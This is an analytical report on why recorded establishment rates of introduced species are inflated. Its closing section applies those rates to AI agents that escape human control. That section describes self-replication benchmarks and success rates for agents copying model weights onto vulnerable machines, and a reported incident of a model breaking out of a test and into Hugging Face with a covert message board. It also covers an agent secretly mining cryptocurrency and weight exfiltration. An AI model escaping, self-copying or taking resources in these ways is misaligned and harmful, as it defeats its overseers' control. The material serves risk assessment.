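Success rises with the number of birds released, up to 1,000, and then falls. Moulton and Cropper grouped the records into 38 size classes and found no significant trend. When they analysed the 832 records individually, larger releases succeeded significantly more often, but they gave this result little weight because the records combine so many species, places and periods.

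Combining records can hide an effect of the number released as well as create one. Game birds and their relatives make up 407 of the 832 records. People released these birds in larger numbers than other birds, and their success rate was the lowest among groups with many records. This probably explains some of the fall in success rate above 1,000 birds.

The 28% for the smallest releases may also be too high. Fewer than 30 birds supposedly founded a population in 23 well-known cases, but the original sources clearly support only two of them, the Midway canaries and the tree sparrows of St Louis. In most of the others, more birds were released nearby or nobody recorded the number of birds. One often-repeated success from two birds goes back to a report of a pair nesting near a settler's house, which does not record how many birds were released. If the 832 records contain similar errors, small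 releases will look more successful than they were.

Redding and colleagues' worldwide study of birds found that location mattered most and that the number released was an important secondary factor. Moulton and Cropper object that even this may overstate the effect of the number released, because the study added together repeated releases and about a fifth of its records were of game birds, which managers often release where the species is already established.

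Evidence from outside New Zealand makes it unlikely that the effect is an accident of that country's records. In Cassey and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect of numbers was stronger than average for New Zealand's acclimatisation societies, but the difference was within the margin of error. The experiments also avoid the problem with the order of events, because the researchers decided how many animals to release before anyone knew which populations would survive. Researchers released the New Zealand broom psyllids outdoors in this way, and larger releases still did better.

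Blackburn, Cassey and their colleagues have shown that the number of birds released affects whether a species establishes, at least when the founding group is small and the species can live in the new location. But this number often does not determine the outcome, as Moulton and Cropper have shown, and historical totals are a poor guide to how many birds an introduction needs. For example, the worldwide data include an entry for 4,114,235 common pheasants, but we can't tell from that total how many were needed to found a population.

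## How unrecorded failures distort the rates

A success rate depends on how many introductions failed as well as how many succeeded, but people record failures much less reliably. An acclimatisation society's minutes may mention that its robins died out, because the society had paid for them, but nobody lists a beetle that crawled out of a crate and died on the dock. Zenni and Nuñez (2012) note in *The elephant in the room* that biologists often ignore failed invasions or report them only as anecdotes. Rago and colleagues call this problem universal in comparative studies of invasive species, and found it worst for unintentional releases.

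### A worked example

Suppose people deliberately introduce 100 species, of which 40 establish, and 100 other species arrive by accident, of which 10 establish. Observers record all the successes, but only 50 of the 60 deliberate failures and 20 of the 90 accidental ones.

| | Deliberate introductions | Accidental arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 40 | 10 |
| Failed | 60 | 90 |
| Failures that somebody recorded | 50 | 20 |
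| True success rate | 40% | 10% |
| Recorded success rate | 44% (40 of 90) | 33% (10 of 30) |

Both recorded rates are too high, but the accidental rate is inflated much more. The deliberate introductions actually established four times as often as the accidental ones, but their recorded rate is only a third higher. The unrecorded failures lower the odds ratio from 6 to 1.6, which is about the same as in the Czech plant records.

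There is a simple rule for how much the odds ratio changes. If people record every success but only a share *f* of the failures, the recorded odds of success are the true odds divided by *f*. So

recorded odds ratio = true odds ratio × (*f* for accidental arrivals ÷ *f* for deliberate introductions)

In the example, *f* is 22% for accidental arrivals and 83% for deliberate introductions, and 6 × 22/83 is about 1.6. The order can even reverse. If people had recorded only 12 of the 90 accidental failures, the recorded accidental rate would have been 45% (10 of 22), slightly above the deliberate one.

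However, deliberate introductions are not always better recorded than accidental ones. A society or government programme records what it releases, but someone who releases an unwanted goldfish into a pond usually doesn't. Small, inconspicuous species can also establish unnoticed for years, which makes their recorded establishment rate too low.

### Birds and mammals

The high published rates for vertebrates have drawn this criticism. In *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (2008), Jeschke found that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds had established, averaged across islands and continents. Mariano Rodriguez-Cabal and Daniel Simberloff exchanged replies with Jeschke about that paper in 2009. They then wrote a short study with Mark Williamson, who originated the tens rule, titled *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native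 birds in Hawaii and Britain* (2012).

Three researchers compared the success of introduced birds in Hawaii and Britain with the figures in an earlier study. They concluded that unrecorded failures had inflated the published establishment rates. The published share of established species that become invasive was also too high, because people report invasive species more often than established species that don't spread. In their view, nobody can properly test the tens rule without data on failures.

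Williamson was defending his own rule, but his objection is sound. Unrecorded failures make the published rates too high, though that doesn't mean the true rate is 10%. For a true rate of 10% to look like 50%, eight out of every nine failures would have to go unrecorded.

Failures of organised releases are much less likely to go unrecorded than failures of accidental introductions, because the staff of a biological control programme, for example, know what they released and where. Yet 33% of insect releases against insect pests established, even with unknown outcomes counted as failures, and so did about 30% of the bird species released in New Zealand.

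Records could more plausibly miss eight out of nine failures among escaped pets. Abellan, Anadón and colleagues (2015), in *Insights into bird invasion trends from long-term data*, tried to list every foreign bird in Spain and Portugal, including those seen only occasionally. At least 1,010 species had been transported there, and 375 of them got into the wild between 1912 and 2012. Of those 375, 32 (9%) established or at least bred regularly, which is close to what the tens rule predicts.

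Better recording is probably one reason this rate is so far below Jeschke's 50%, but the two figures also cover different kinds of introduction. Most of the recent Iberian introductions were cage birds that escaped by accident, and a single escaped bird has little chance of founding a population. Older catalogues consist mainly of planned releases. A complete list therefore adds many introductions that were always unlikely to succeed. Someone estimating the risk from the cage-bird trade needs to count these, though someone planning a release can ignore them.

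Uneven recording could also explain some of the difference between mammals and birds. By the rule above, equally successful mammals and birds could show rates of 79% and 50% if people recorded mammal failures about a quarter as often as bird failures. Birdwatchers report unusual escaped birds, while few people look for stray rodents. But many introduced mammals were deer and other game that people watched closely, so uneven recording is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

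The British Ornithologists' Union (BOU), which maintains Britain's official bird list, has a separate category for introduced and escaped species without a self-sustaining population. This is close to a register of failed introductions, and the BOU asks birdwatchers to report these species to local recorders. But BOU's *Category E species* leaves out doubtful cases and species that nobody has recorded since the start of 1950, so many nineteenth-century failures are missing. It also contains birds that are not failed introductions in the usual sense. According to BOU's *Revision of Category E of the British List*, these include species that have both escaped in Britain and arrived naturally, such as the cackling goose, and native birds that conservationists have released, such as the corncrake. Anyone using the list to calculate a success rate would have to remove these birds first.

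Even a documented failure can be mistaken for a success. The starlings released in Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892 failed to establish, but the releaser wrote that they "have since increased remarkably well", and another observer reported seeing some there in 1901. Moulton and Cropper point out that a later author dated the first record of starlings in Oregon to 1943, so the earlier birds must have died out. People tend to write about a release while it is going well, and may never report that it later failed.

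### Introductions with no record

Some species also establish without any record of their introduction. Jeschke and Strayer counted 35 recorded introductions of North American fish to Europe, of which 17 had established (49%). Two more North American species were living in Europe, but their introductions had not been recorded.

Adding the two unrecorded successes and no failures would have biased the rate upwards, because other unrecorded introductions had presumably failed and left no trace. Jeschke and Strayer instead assumed that unrecorded introductions succeed as often as recorded ones. On that assumption, the 19 established species are 49% of about 39 introductions, four more than the records show.

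This is a sensible way to estimate the number of introductions, but it can't correct the success rate, because it assumes that rate is right. Unrecorded introductions were probably smaller than recorded ones and more often accidental, so they may well have failed more often. If only 10% of them succeeded, the two successes would imply 20 unrecorded introductions, bringing the total to 55 and the success rate to 35%.

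Records can also omit some releases of a species that did establish. In *Successful population establishment from small introductions*, King and Reed (2016) found that some species thought to have established from very few birds had been released more often than the records showed. If a compendium lists only one release and one success, the species looks like a better coloniser than it was.

### The Seventies Rule for marine species

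Marine species show most clearly how unrecorded failures can distort the rates. Most foreign marine invertebrates and seaweeds arrive by accident, on ships' hulls, in ballast water or with farmed shellfish. Coppis and Gittenberger (2024), in *Seventies Rule for the Establishment of Non-Native Marine Species*, propose that a newly detected species has a 76% chance of establishing, which is higher than one might expect for accidental arrivals. That figure leaves out species that died out before anyone detected them.

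The study used 27 published lists of foreign marine species. In 16 regions of the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean, an average of 76% of the species first detected between 1991 and 2020 had established, and the share ranged from 52% to 94% by region. The other lists cover different periods or seas, but more than half of the species in each had established.

| Region | Share of detected species that established |
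|---|---|
| Turkish Black Sea coast | 100% |
| Madeira | 95% |
| Netherlands | 93% |
| Baltic Sea | 77% |
| Average of the 16 main regions | 76% |
| New Zealand | 73% |
| South Africa | 73% |
| Brazil | 67% |
| Mediterranean coast of France | 52% |

The marine lists are much more likely to leave out most of the failures than to give true success rates. If these rates were true, stray larvae from ships would establish as often as the freshwater fish that people wanted in the wild (76% in Ruesink's data), and more often than the European freshwater species in *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* (63%).

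A marine animal can fail at many points before anyone sees it. Most larvae released with ballast water presumably die in open water. A larva that settles on a floating dock in summer may die in the first cold winter, or survive with no mate nearby. Divers and biologists survey a given dock once a season at best, and often only once in several years, so they mostly find species that have already survived these dangers and become fairly common.

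The way species were chosen for the study moves the starting point later still. Coppis and Gittenberger excluded any species found only on ships' hulls, as drifting larvae or washed up on beaches. In the New Zealand data alone, this removed 86 species known only from hulls. The exclusion is reasonable, since an animal on a hull has not yet settled anywhere, but it leaves out species that arrived and failed to settle.

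The test for establishment was also easy to pass. Where the Dutch and Irish lists did not record whether a species had established, sightings in the same area in different years were enough. A busy port can receive new larvae every year, so a species that dies out each winter and arrives again each spring could count as established.

Unrecorded failures can greatly inflate the measured establishment rate. Suppose that 1,000 species reach a coast and 100 of them establish, as the tens rule predicts. If biologists find all 100 but detect only 32 of the 900 that fail, their list will contain 132 species, of which 76% established. Because nobody knows what share of failures biologists detect, the Seventies Rule is compatible with a true rate of 10% per arrival or a much higher one.

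Coppis and Gittenberger acknowledge that many introductions may go unnoticed, and that calling their percentage the success rate of introduced species is inaccurate. They still conclude that the tens rule is highly inaccurate for marine species, and suggest that invasions follow different principles at sea. A list of detected species doesn't support that conclusion. Their rule is better suited to its practical purpose, helping a manager decide what to do about a new animal on a dock. That animal has already been detected, so 76% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will stay.

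They also think the rule may underestimate establishment in poorly monitored regions. The Netherlands, which has regular surveys, has an establishment rate of 93%, while Mediterranean France, which has no comparable programme, has 52%. Surveying the same docks every year can raise the rate by confirming that species have persisted. But searching widely for newcomers can lower it by finding more species that soon vanish, as probably happened when Czech botanists began to study man-made habitats closely.

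The French rate may also be low because more species actually fail there. Species reach that coast from the cooler Atlantic and the warmer eastern Mediterranean, and the water may be too warm for some and too cold for others. For example, the shrimp *Penaeus aztecus* is abundant in the eastern Mediterranean and has reached a French port about 60 miles from Marseille, but does not seem to have established there.

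### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start counting deliberate and accidental introductions at the same point, such as the first day in the wild, and record each one before anyone knew its outcome. Researchers would search equally hard for both kinds and apply the same test for establishment. They would also compare similar species in the same region and keep checking for years after the last arrival.

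For accidental arrivals, this would mean opening a random sample of containers, counting the live organisms in them, and surveying the areas around ports for the same species. Records of routine port interceptions are a poor substitute because inspectors tend to search where they expect to find problems.

An experiment can replace some of this work. New Zealand researchers released psyllids in groups of 2 to 270, and they knew about every failure because they had set up all 55 colonies themselves. Their smallest groups were about the size of an accidental arrival. But they put the insects on the right plant, whereas insects that arrive in cargo have to find it.

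Several existing data sets meet some of these conditions:

| Data set | Routes covered | Failures included |
|---|---|---|
| Global Avian Invasions Atlas | Mostly deliberate | Many, but not single escaped birds |
| Birds in Spain and Portugal | Releases at first, later mostly escaped cage birds | Many, including birds seen only occasionally |
| Ants intercepted in New Zealand | Accidental | Only species that inspectors found |
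| Kraus's reptiles and amphibians | Both | Many, but fewer of the accidental ones |
| Czech plants | Both | Plants that grew in the wild and did not establish |

The bird atlas is the largest dataset. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* used 18,544 of its records to calculate a success rate for each of 688 species. But the atlas has a separate record for each reference, so a famous success may appear many more times than an obscure failure. It also contains little about accidental transport.

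The Czech plant list comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same botanists recorded deliberate and accidental introductions in one country, using the same definitions. The casual plants on the list are the introductions that failed to establish, but the list omits seeds that never sprouted and plants that died before a botanist saw them.

Those omissions could matter a lot. Of the list's 697 accidental arrivals, 126 (18%) established and 571 did not. If botanists missed as many accidental failures as they recorded, the true rate would be 10%. If they also recorded every failure among deliberate introductions, the odds ratio would double from 1.8 to 3.6. But they must have missed some deliberate failures too, since a seedling beside a garden wall is easy to overlook or mistake for something planted. The odds ratio would then be lower than 3.6, and if they missed the same share of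 failures in both groups, it would still be 1.8.

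## AI agents deployed on purpose

By the standard used for species, an AI agent would count as established if it kept running and getting the computing power or money it needed after everyone entitled to support it had stopped doing so. They include the company that runs the model, the customer who pays for it and anyone who knowingly lends it a machine.

Nearly all the agents in use in late 2026 are more like a crop or a restocked pheasant than an established species. Companies host them and customers pay for them, and they would stop running if the hosting stopped, however common they are.

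Some cases are less clear. A thief who runs a stolen copy of an agent has become its keeper, so the copy would be established only if it kept running after the thief, too, stopped supporting it. An agent that rented its own server by selling work to strangers would count as established, since its customers would be paying for the work and might not know that it had no owner. An agent that depended on donations from enthusiasts would not count, even if it ran for years.

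The definition also needs a minimum period. An agent with a month of prepaid hosting can run for a month without help, just as a farmed pheasant can survive for a while after its release. The test should start only when the agent has used up the resources its supporters left it.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published definition, describing four levels between an ordinary agent and one that supports itself.

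| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks while a sponsor supplies accounts, computing power and money | The sponsor ends the process or cancels its access |
| 2 | Hold money and earn at least as much as it costs to run | Its host shuts it down |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | People remove copies faster than new ones start |
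| 4 | Also change its own strategies and code when conditions change | No single company or authority could easily stop it |

Level 3 is the best match for establishment. A level 2 agent can pay its way, but it still depends on one host.

Even level 2 is demanding, because the agent's expected income has to cover the costs of the model, servers, outside tools, transaction fees and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post before costs. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance jobs on which one of the best agents completed only 2.5%. That figure is now old, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a report by the research organisation Palisade, cites an estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

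Nobody has reported an agent that reached level 3 outside a test. The best-known escape happened in 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack computer systems. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) reports that the model got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It captured security credentials and carried out thousands of actions over a weekend.

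In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses this incident to distinguish breaking out of a test environment and breaking into someone else's system, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. In the terms used for species, the incident was at most a casual occurrence. It did harm without any agent becoming established, so an establishment rate can't measure the whole risk from agents.

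### When more agents help

Qu and colleagues' condition for level 3 is that new copies start faster than people remove old ones. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, turn the same idea into a population model. Suppose there are *N* agents and each tries, independently, to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over the same period, a fraction μ of the existing agents run out of money, lose access or get shut down. The expected change in the population is then

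*N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ. If each success adds one agent (κ = 1) and 20% of agents disappear per round (μ = 0.2), *q* has to exceed 20%. Below that, any population eventually disappears, though a million agents take longer than ten. This corresponds to *p* = 0 in Duncan's formula, where *p* is each founder's chance of leaving a surviving line.

Cooperation can change this, so Crawley and Tanaka replace *q* with a joint probability of success, *p*(*N*), that rises with the number of agents working together. They treat each attempt as a search through possible sequences of steps. Each further step multiplies the number of sequences to check, so extra work brings diminishing returns.

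Suppose ten agents working together have a 10% chance of success per round, and ten times as much work reduces the failure rate by a fifth. A hundred agents would then fail 72% of the time instead of 90%, and succeed 28% of the time. If each group loses 20% of its agents per round and gains one new agent per existing agent after each success, the group of ten would shrink on average and the group of a hundred would grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks below a certain size and grows above it.

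Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model. It assumes that the supply of machines never runs short and that a large population is no more likely to attract attention than a small one. Both assumptions favour growth, and neither would hold for long if the population kept growing. But the model shows why a safety test on a few agents might not predict what thousands would do. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure how the agents' joint abilities change. They also report that agents already cooperated in the Hugging Face incident, setting up a message board inside OpenAI's systems to share the vulnerabilities they found.

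### Numbers, new versions, selection and care

AI agents far outnumber the founders in any species introduction, except perhaps those of insects and fish. In October 2026, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had signed up for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. Companies also run many agents on a single problem. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids flow.

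But 10 million accounts are more like 10 million potted plants of one variety in the same greenhouse than 10 million founders in the wild. In the experiments on founders, more animals helped because each had some chance of leaving descendants where the researchers put it. An agent on its provider's servers has no such chance unless it first gets out.

Companies replace their models every few months, which resembles releasing a species repeatedly. Palisade's tests, published in May 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. By November, Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for most work and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2. The acclimatisation societies mostly sent more birds of the same species, but each new model is usually more capable than the last, so an introduction that failed with one version may succeed with a later one.

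Companies select models for usefulness, as the societies selected birds that would eat insects and survive the winter. Customers pay for agents that work for hours without supervision, recover from mistakes, write software and handle accounts, and some of these traits would also help an agent support itself. Customers also want agents that stay within their permissions and stop when told to, so companies select for traits that make agents easier to control too. Which kind of selection matters more probably depends on how well developers can test for obedience in situations they didn't foresee.

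Engineers take excellent care of agents by keeping the servers running, repairing faults and installing improvements, and customers supply money and passwords. This is care in captivity, which helped quail and garden plants much less than care in the place where they had to survive. Such care does little to prepare an agent to find its own server.

Some agents have nevertheless taken resources that nobody gave them. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a Chinese AI agent had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency in secret. To become established, an agent would have to take resources in a similar way and keep doing so after its original operators had cut it off.

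### Downloadable and stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. Of the things AI companies ordinarily do, publishing weights is the most like releasing a species, because the developer can't recall the copies.

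However, the weights are more like seed than a released animal, because they do nothing until somebody supplies a computer, electricity and the software that lets a model act as an agent. Most downloaded copies run for a person or company that wants them, so a downloadable model could run on a million machines without counting as established under the definition above.

Publishing a model's weights mainly changes who can withdraw support. A single company can switch off a model it hosts, but a downloadable model stays in use until everyone with a copy stops running it. American ornamental plants were more likely to establish if nurseries had sold them in more places. Similarly, a model with more users is more likely to reach someone careless or someone who wants it to run by itself.

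Deliberately setting a self-copying agent loose would be a release in the full sense. In its report, Palisade treats this separately from an agent copying itself on its own initiative, which Palisade thinks faces additional barriers. It warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. Qu and colleagues suggest that someone might do so for profit or as an open-ended experiment. One determined person can have a large effect, as Stewart Smith did when he stocked New Zealand's North Island with coarse fish from his garage.

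Leaked or stolen weights are the accidental counterpart of deliberate deployment. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. An agent might also copy its own weights out of its developer's systems. Anthropic has studied this possibility in fictional test scenarios.

A leaked copy of a model is identical to an official one, so it should do equally well under the same conditions. But an official release has some advantages, because hosting companies offer the model, programmers adapt it and many more people run it. If a thief keeps stolen weights secret, only a few copies may ever exist. Any difference in how well published and stolen models do would therefore come mostly from the number of copies and the help they receive, as it seems to with species.

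### Tests of copying and survival

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, tests whether AI models can obtain resources, get weights out of a computer system, install a copy elsewhere and keep it running. Five leading models succeeded at many of the component tasks, but the researchers concluded that none was a credible threat. The models struggled with cloud companies' identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

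The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses *RepliBench* to track later models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of the abilities were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings and still could not reliably pass identity checks.

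Identity checks matter less if an agent breaks into other people's computers instead of renting its own. In Palisade's tests, an agent had to get into a vulnerable computer and start a working copy of a model there, along with the software and instructions that made it an agent. Palisade Research reports these success rates:

| Agent's model | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own weights | 6–19% |
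| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen weights | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen weights | 81% |

The copies could repeat the process on another computer. The most successful agent, which ran on Claude, copied a different model because it had no access to Claude's weights. The next generation would have had the copied model's abilities.

Under Crawley and Tanaka's condition, if each success adds one copy, an agent that succeeds 33% of the time can sustain a population only if fewer than a third of the copies disappear during the time an attempt takes. The test computers all had a known type of weakness, so the rate against ordinary computers would be lower. However, an agent can make many attempts with few resources, and a failed attempt need not destroy the copy that made it.

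In October, Anthropic published a test on cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether small models could spread across household devices. The models could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in a closed test network in four of five trials, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

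In a separate experiment, the researchers ran a medium-sized model across 15 television boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each (Wright, 2026, *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’*), or roughly $825 in total. The model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. That is very slow for an agent, but Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population of such agents could still double within days. They expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

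Critics objected that the test made success too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He has a point about hacking, because the test devices had an open connection that required no login. The model directing the process also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge both limits and call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

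The New Zealand psyllids also had an easy start, but the researchers then left the colonies alone for six years. None of the published AI tests includes an equivalent period in which copies must pay for or find their own computing power while people try to remove them. The tests therefore measure reproduction much better than establishment. Wright reports that Anthropic considers a full "rogue replicator" theoretical for now, but it advises people to prepare for a world where such systems are "here to stay".

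### Estimates that start after arrival

Other writers have used introduced species as a guide to AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes invasive species on islands among its historical analogies for the risks of artificial superintelligence. The most detailed numerical attempt is Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which collects reference classes for the risk from AI with superhuman general abilities. One class is species that arrive with new capabilities, including humans and invasive mammals.

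| Event | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of large animal species that died out after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same share, averaged over the eight species of great ape | 6% |
| The same share, averaged over about 450 primate species | 0.1% |
| Increase in an island bird's chance of extinction for each mammal predator introduced | 0.58% |
| Increase for each plant-eating mammal introduced | 0% |
| Share of species that one invasive mammal species will eventually wipe out | 0.31% |

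The first three figures all come from the same extinctions. Freitas-Groff divides by the number of apes or primates because humans are the only ones known to have caused extinctions on this scale. The estimate therefore changes by a factor of 450 depending on whether AI resembles humans or an average primate. The difference between predators and plant-eaters also suggests that the harm depends heavily on what the newcomer does.

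Freitas-Groff combined these figures with others from technology, product defects and known extinction risks. Depending on the method, the starting estimate for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of roughly 0.03% to 4%. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI will control is much higher, with averages of 16% to 26%. People would not necessarily have lost control of those resources, since AI could be managing them on people's behalf.

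None of these is an establishment rate. The bird figures measure harm from mammals already living on the islands. Estimating the harm from a newly arrived mammal would require multiplying those figures by its chance of establishing. The 79% that Jeschke found for mammals would reduce 0.58% to 0.46%, and the tens rule's 10% would reduce it to 0.06%. No published estimate for AI appears to include this step.

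### Why 10% may be too low

The strongest reason to start with an estimate above 10% is that most deliberate introductions have established at higher rates. A third of insects released to control pests established, as did three-quarters of the fish that people wanted in the wild. Agents combine the advantages of these introductions, including large numbers, repeated attempts and careful selection.

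Agents also avoid some of the problems that made introductions fail. They don't weaken on a long voyage, and like the Brahminy blind snake, they don't need a mate, so one working copy could in principle be enough to establish a population.

The internet also offers many different places to settle, just as widely introduced fish had many countries to settle in. An agent that failed on well-defended cloud servers might still settle on household devices whose owners rarely update them. It could also try many kinds of machine in a day, whereas a game department needed years to try a species in several counties.

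An agent that survived by using other people's computers would last longer if nobody noticed it, so records of agents could leave out the successful ones, unlike records of species, which mostly leave out failures. This is only a possibility, and the lack of reports is not evidence that hidden agents exist.

This argument is most persuasive for downloadable models that someone deliberately sets loose. That person would choose a suitable model, release many copies and try again after a failure, much as biological control staff do with a species.

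### Why domestication may be a better comparison

The main objection to comparing hosted agents with introduced species is that hosted agents have never been introduced in the ecological sense. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) observes that all current AI systems remain under human control and that people design them for human purposes. Companies can also withdraw support from all copies of a hosted model at once, whereas acclimatisation societies had no way to remove all the sparrows they had released.

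A hosted agent therefore resembles an imported plant that is still in the garden. Under the tens rule, such a plant has a 1% chance of establishing. The rate in the Czech garden survey was higher, but many of those plants had been setting seed outdoors for generations. A hosted agent leaves behind nothing comparable to a seed when the company deletes it.

Copies of one model also tend to succeed or fail together. If one Muse agent can't obtain a server without help, the millions of others probably can't either, and if a security company learns to recognise one copy, it can recognise them all. Ten million accounts are therefore much closer to one trial than to ten million. But a rare success is more dangerous when the agents are copies, because a method that works for one will probably work for the rest.

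Domestication can make a species less able to live without people. Maize can't spread its own seed, because farmers have bred it to keep its kernels on the cob. If companies keep selecting agents that rely on supplied tools, accounts and supervision, agents could also become less able to operate without people.

But domestication is not a reliable safeguard. Pigs, goats and cats have gone wild in many parts of the world. A domesticated pig can still find its own food, whereas the traits that make maize useful clearly do not help it survive without farmers. The question for agents is whether the traits that make them useful also let them obtain computing power and money. Companies are training agents to work for longer without supervision, which makes them more like pigs in this respect.

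People would also fight back against unwanted agents. New Zealand's settlers shot and poisoned introduced birds without getting rid of them, but a software company can sometimes close the same security hole on millions of machines within days. This defence is weaker against downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw, and on devices that never receive updates.

### Applying the rates

Applying the odds ratios for deliberate introduction to the tens rule's 10% gave rates of 17% to 33%. To use these rates for agents, we have to decide what counts as one introduction. If each Muse account counted as one, a 10% rate would predict a million established agents from Muse alone, but nobody has found one. It makes much more sense to count each model once, as biologists usually count each species once per place.

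The rates also depend on where we start counting. The figures of 10%, 17% and 33% apply only to models that already run without anyone looking after them. If a hosted agent has a 10% chance of getting that far, its rates fall to 1%, 1.7% and 3.3%. That 10% comes from the tens rule for introduced species, and nobody knows the true figure for agents.

Suppose that ten different models get out. If their chances of establishing are independent, at least one will probably establish. But all ten might depend on the same conditions, such as whether an agent can obtain enough computing power without its owner's help. The table applies the earlier ceiling example to this case. Its first column gives the chance that conditions suit any of the ten models, and the other columns give the chance that at least one establishes.

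| Chance that conditions are suitable | 10% per model | 17% per model | 33% per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 26% | 34% | 39% |
| 5% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

The 40% comes from the earlier example, and the 5% is a more pessimistic guess about the agents' prospects. Neither is an estimate for AI, but choosing between them changes the result far more than choosing between 10% and 33%. The advantage of deliberate release, which is all the species records can measure here, matters less than how suitable the internet is for unsupported agents.

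A higher success rate per model also makes past failures stronger evidence that conditions are unsuitable. In the earlier example, each model had a 10% chance of success in suitable conditions, and ten failures lowered the probability of such conditions from 40% to 19%. If each model's chance were 33%, ten failures would lower that probability to about 1%, because at least one model would almost certainly have succeeded in suitable conditions. Somebody who thinks that deliberate release gives agents a large advantage should therefore give more weight to a run of failures than somebody who accepts the tens rule.

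AI agents have not yet had a clear run of failures of this kind. A hosted agent that never left its provider's servers doesn't count as a failure to establish because, like a hen in a coop, it was never let out. Many downloadable models have been available for years, but nobody has counted how often people left one running without support. Failures by older models are also weak evidence about newer ones. Dung beetles released at cold sites in Australia kept failing because neither the beetles nor the climate changed much, whereas developers release a more capable model every few months.
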